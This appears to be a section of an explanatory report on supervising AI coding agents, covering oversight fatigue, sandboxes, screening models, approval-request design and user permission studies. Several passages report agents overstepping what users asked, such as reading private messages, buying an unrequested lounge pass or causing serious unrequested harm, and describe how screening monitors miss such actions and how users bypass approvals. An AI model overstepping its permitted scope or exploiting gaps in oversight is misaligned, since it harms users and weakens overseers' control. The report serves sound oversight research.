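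### Fatigue from supervising AI

Watching an agent instead of answering its requests may replace many small interruptions with one long effort. The phrase "AI brain fry", which news outlets reported on widely in 2026, comes from *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. They define it as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about it.

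According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced "brain fry". People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Particle News reports that workers who did a lot of oversight described 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little.

The survey asked people at one point in time, so it cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. People in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired. The survey also did not separate approval requests from other kinds of oversight. ITPro reports fatigue rates of 26% in marketing and 18% in software engineering. If approval requests were the main cause, software engineers would probably have the higher rate, because people use agents most in software.

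In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers reported both. They found it hardest to understand code they had not written and to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Most of that work would remain if approval requests were removed.

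### Sandboxes and automatic screening

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files an agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. The agent can act within those limits without asking and requests approval only to go beyond them. In *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic reported that a sandbox cut requests by 84% in its internal use. Cursor reported that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies started from different products and settings, so the difference in their figures does not show that one sandbox is better.

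Screening goes further by having a second model judge the actions that would otherwise need approval. Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions into three levels:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, and anything the user has specifically allowed | Runs at once |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs at once, because the user can review and reverse the change |
| Other commands, web access and changes outside the project | The screening model decides |

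The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to allow an action it should block. In Anthropic's early tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

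Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the model would block eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be correct. That is not much better than the sepsis alerts, but the agent handles most of these false alarms without interrupting a person. After a block, the agent tries another way, and it goes back to the user if the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

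Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. To support the change, it compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. However, users had chosen their own mode, and the comparison does not show how often each kind of session was flagged.

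OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar feature in the company's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI says that with this feature Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of what it reviews. That figure is as ambiguous as the approval rate for human reviewers. OpenAI also reports good results on tests with dangerous actions, which are better evidence than the approval rate.

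### When a request is worth making

Horvitz's rule for unrequested help can be adapted to approval requests. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the time lost if it goes ahead, *C* the time it takes to answer a request, and *d* the chance that the person refuses a harmful action. Asking prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *H*, so it is worthwhile if:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*d* × *H*)

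Suppose that answering takes ten seconds and a harmful action would take ten hours to repair.

| Share of harmful actions the person refuses | Ask if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 1 in 600 |
| 5% (testers after 50 requests) | 1 in 180 |

For an action with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, asking for approval is worthwhile if the person reads every request but a waste of time if the person behaves like the testers. In the second case the risk remains, so protection has to come from something else, such as a sandbox or a screening model.

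The formula treats *d* as fixed, but designers hope that people who receive fewer requests will read them more carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests this. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or refuse every action individually, and another answered only the requests that a screening model passed on. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

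| | Ask every time | Automatic screening | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The screening model forwarded all seven unrequested actions for approval. These made up 70% of the requests in that group, compared with 39% when the assistant asked every time. People in the screened group also spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds compared with eight, but approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. In this study, fewer and more relevant requests did not make people stricter.

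Rules set in advance did worst, mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then, when the agent asked, approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes and did not involve anyone's real money or messages. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveler might welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

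Each way of asking makes different errors likely:

| Design | Likely errors |
|---|---|
| Ask every time | People approve harmful actions unread, or turn the requests off |
| Ask by level of risk | The software rates a harmful action as safe, and the person takes its silence as reassurance |
| Ask once for a class of actions | The approval covers later actions that the person did not foresee |
| Act within limits and report | The agent does damage inside the limits, and the person finds out late or misses it in the report |

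A design that asks for approval every time often turns into one of the other designs without anyone planning it. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests bypassed. These users had the least protection, although the default setting was the strictest. Anthropic's auto mode now ignores the broadest advance-approval rules so that the screening model can check the commands they cover.

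Letting an agent act within limits works best for tasks that people can inspect and reverse, such as edits to a project that keeps its old versions. It depends on someone setting the limits correctly, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, and on someone reading the agent's report. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it and reviewed the result, rather than relying on any one kind of check.

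People may pay the most attention to an approval request when the agent is presenting a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. A plan comes before the work starts and describes the aim in ordinary language, while a typical action request shows one line of code in the middle of a task. People may reject plans over matters of taste, so the 39% does not prove that they would notice a dangerous one. An approved plan also does not guarantee that every later action will follow it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's individual actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.
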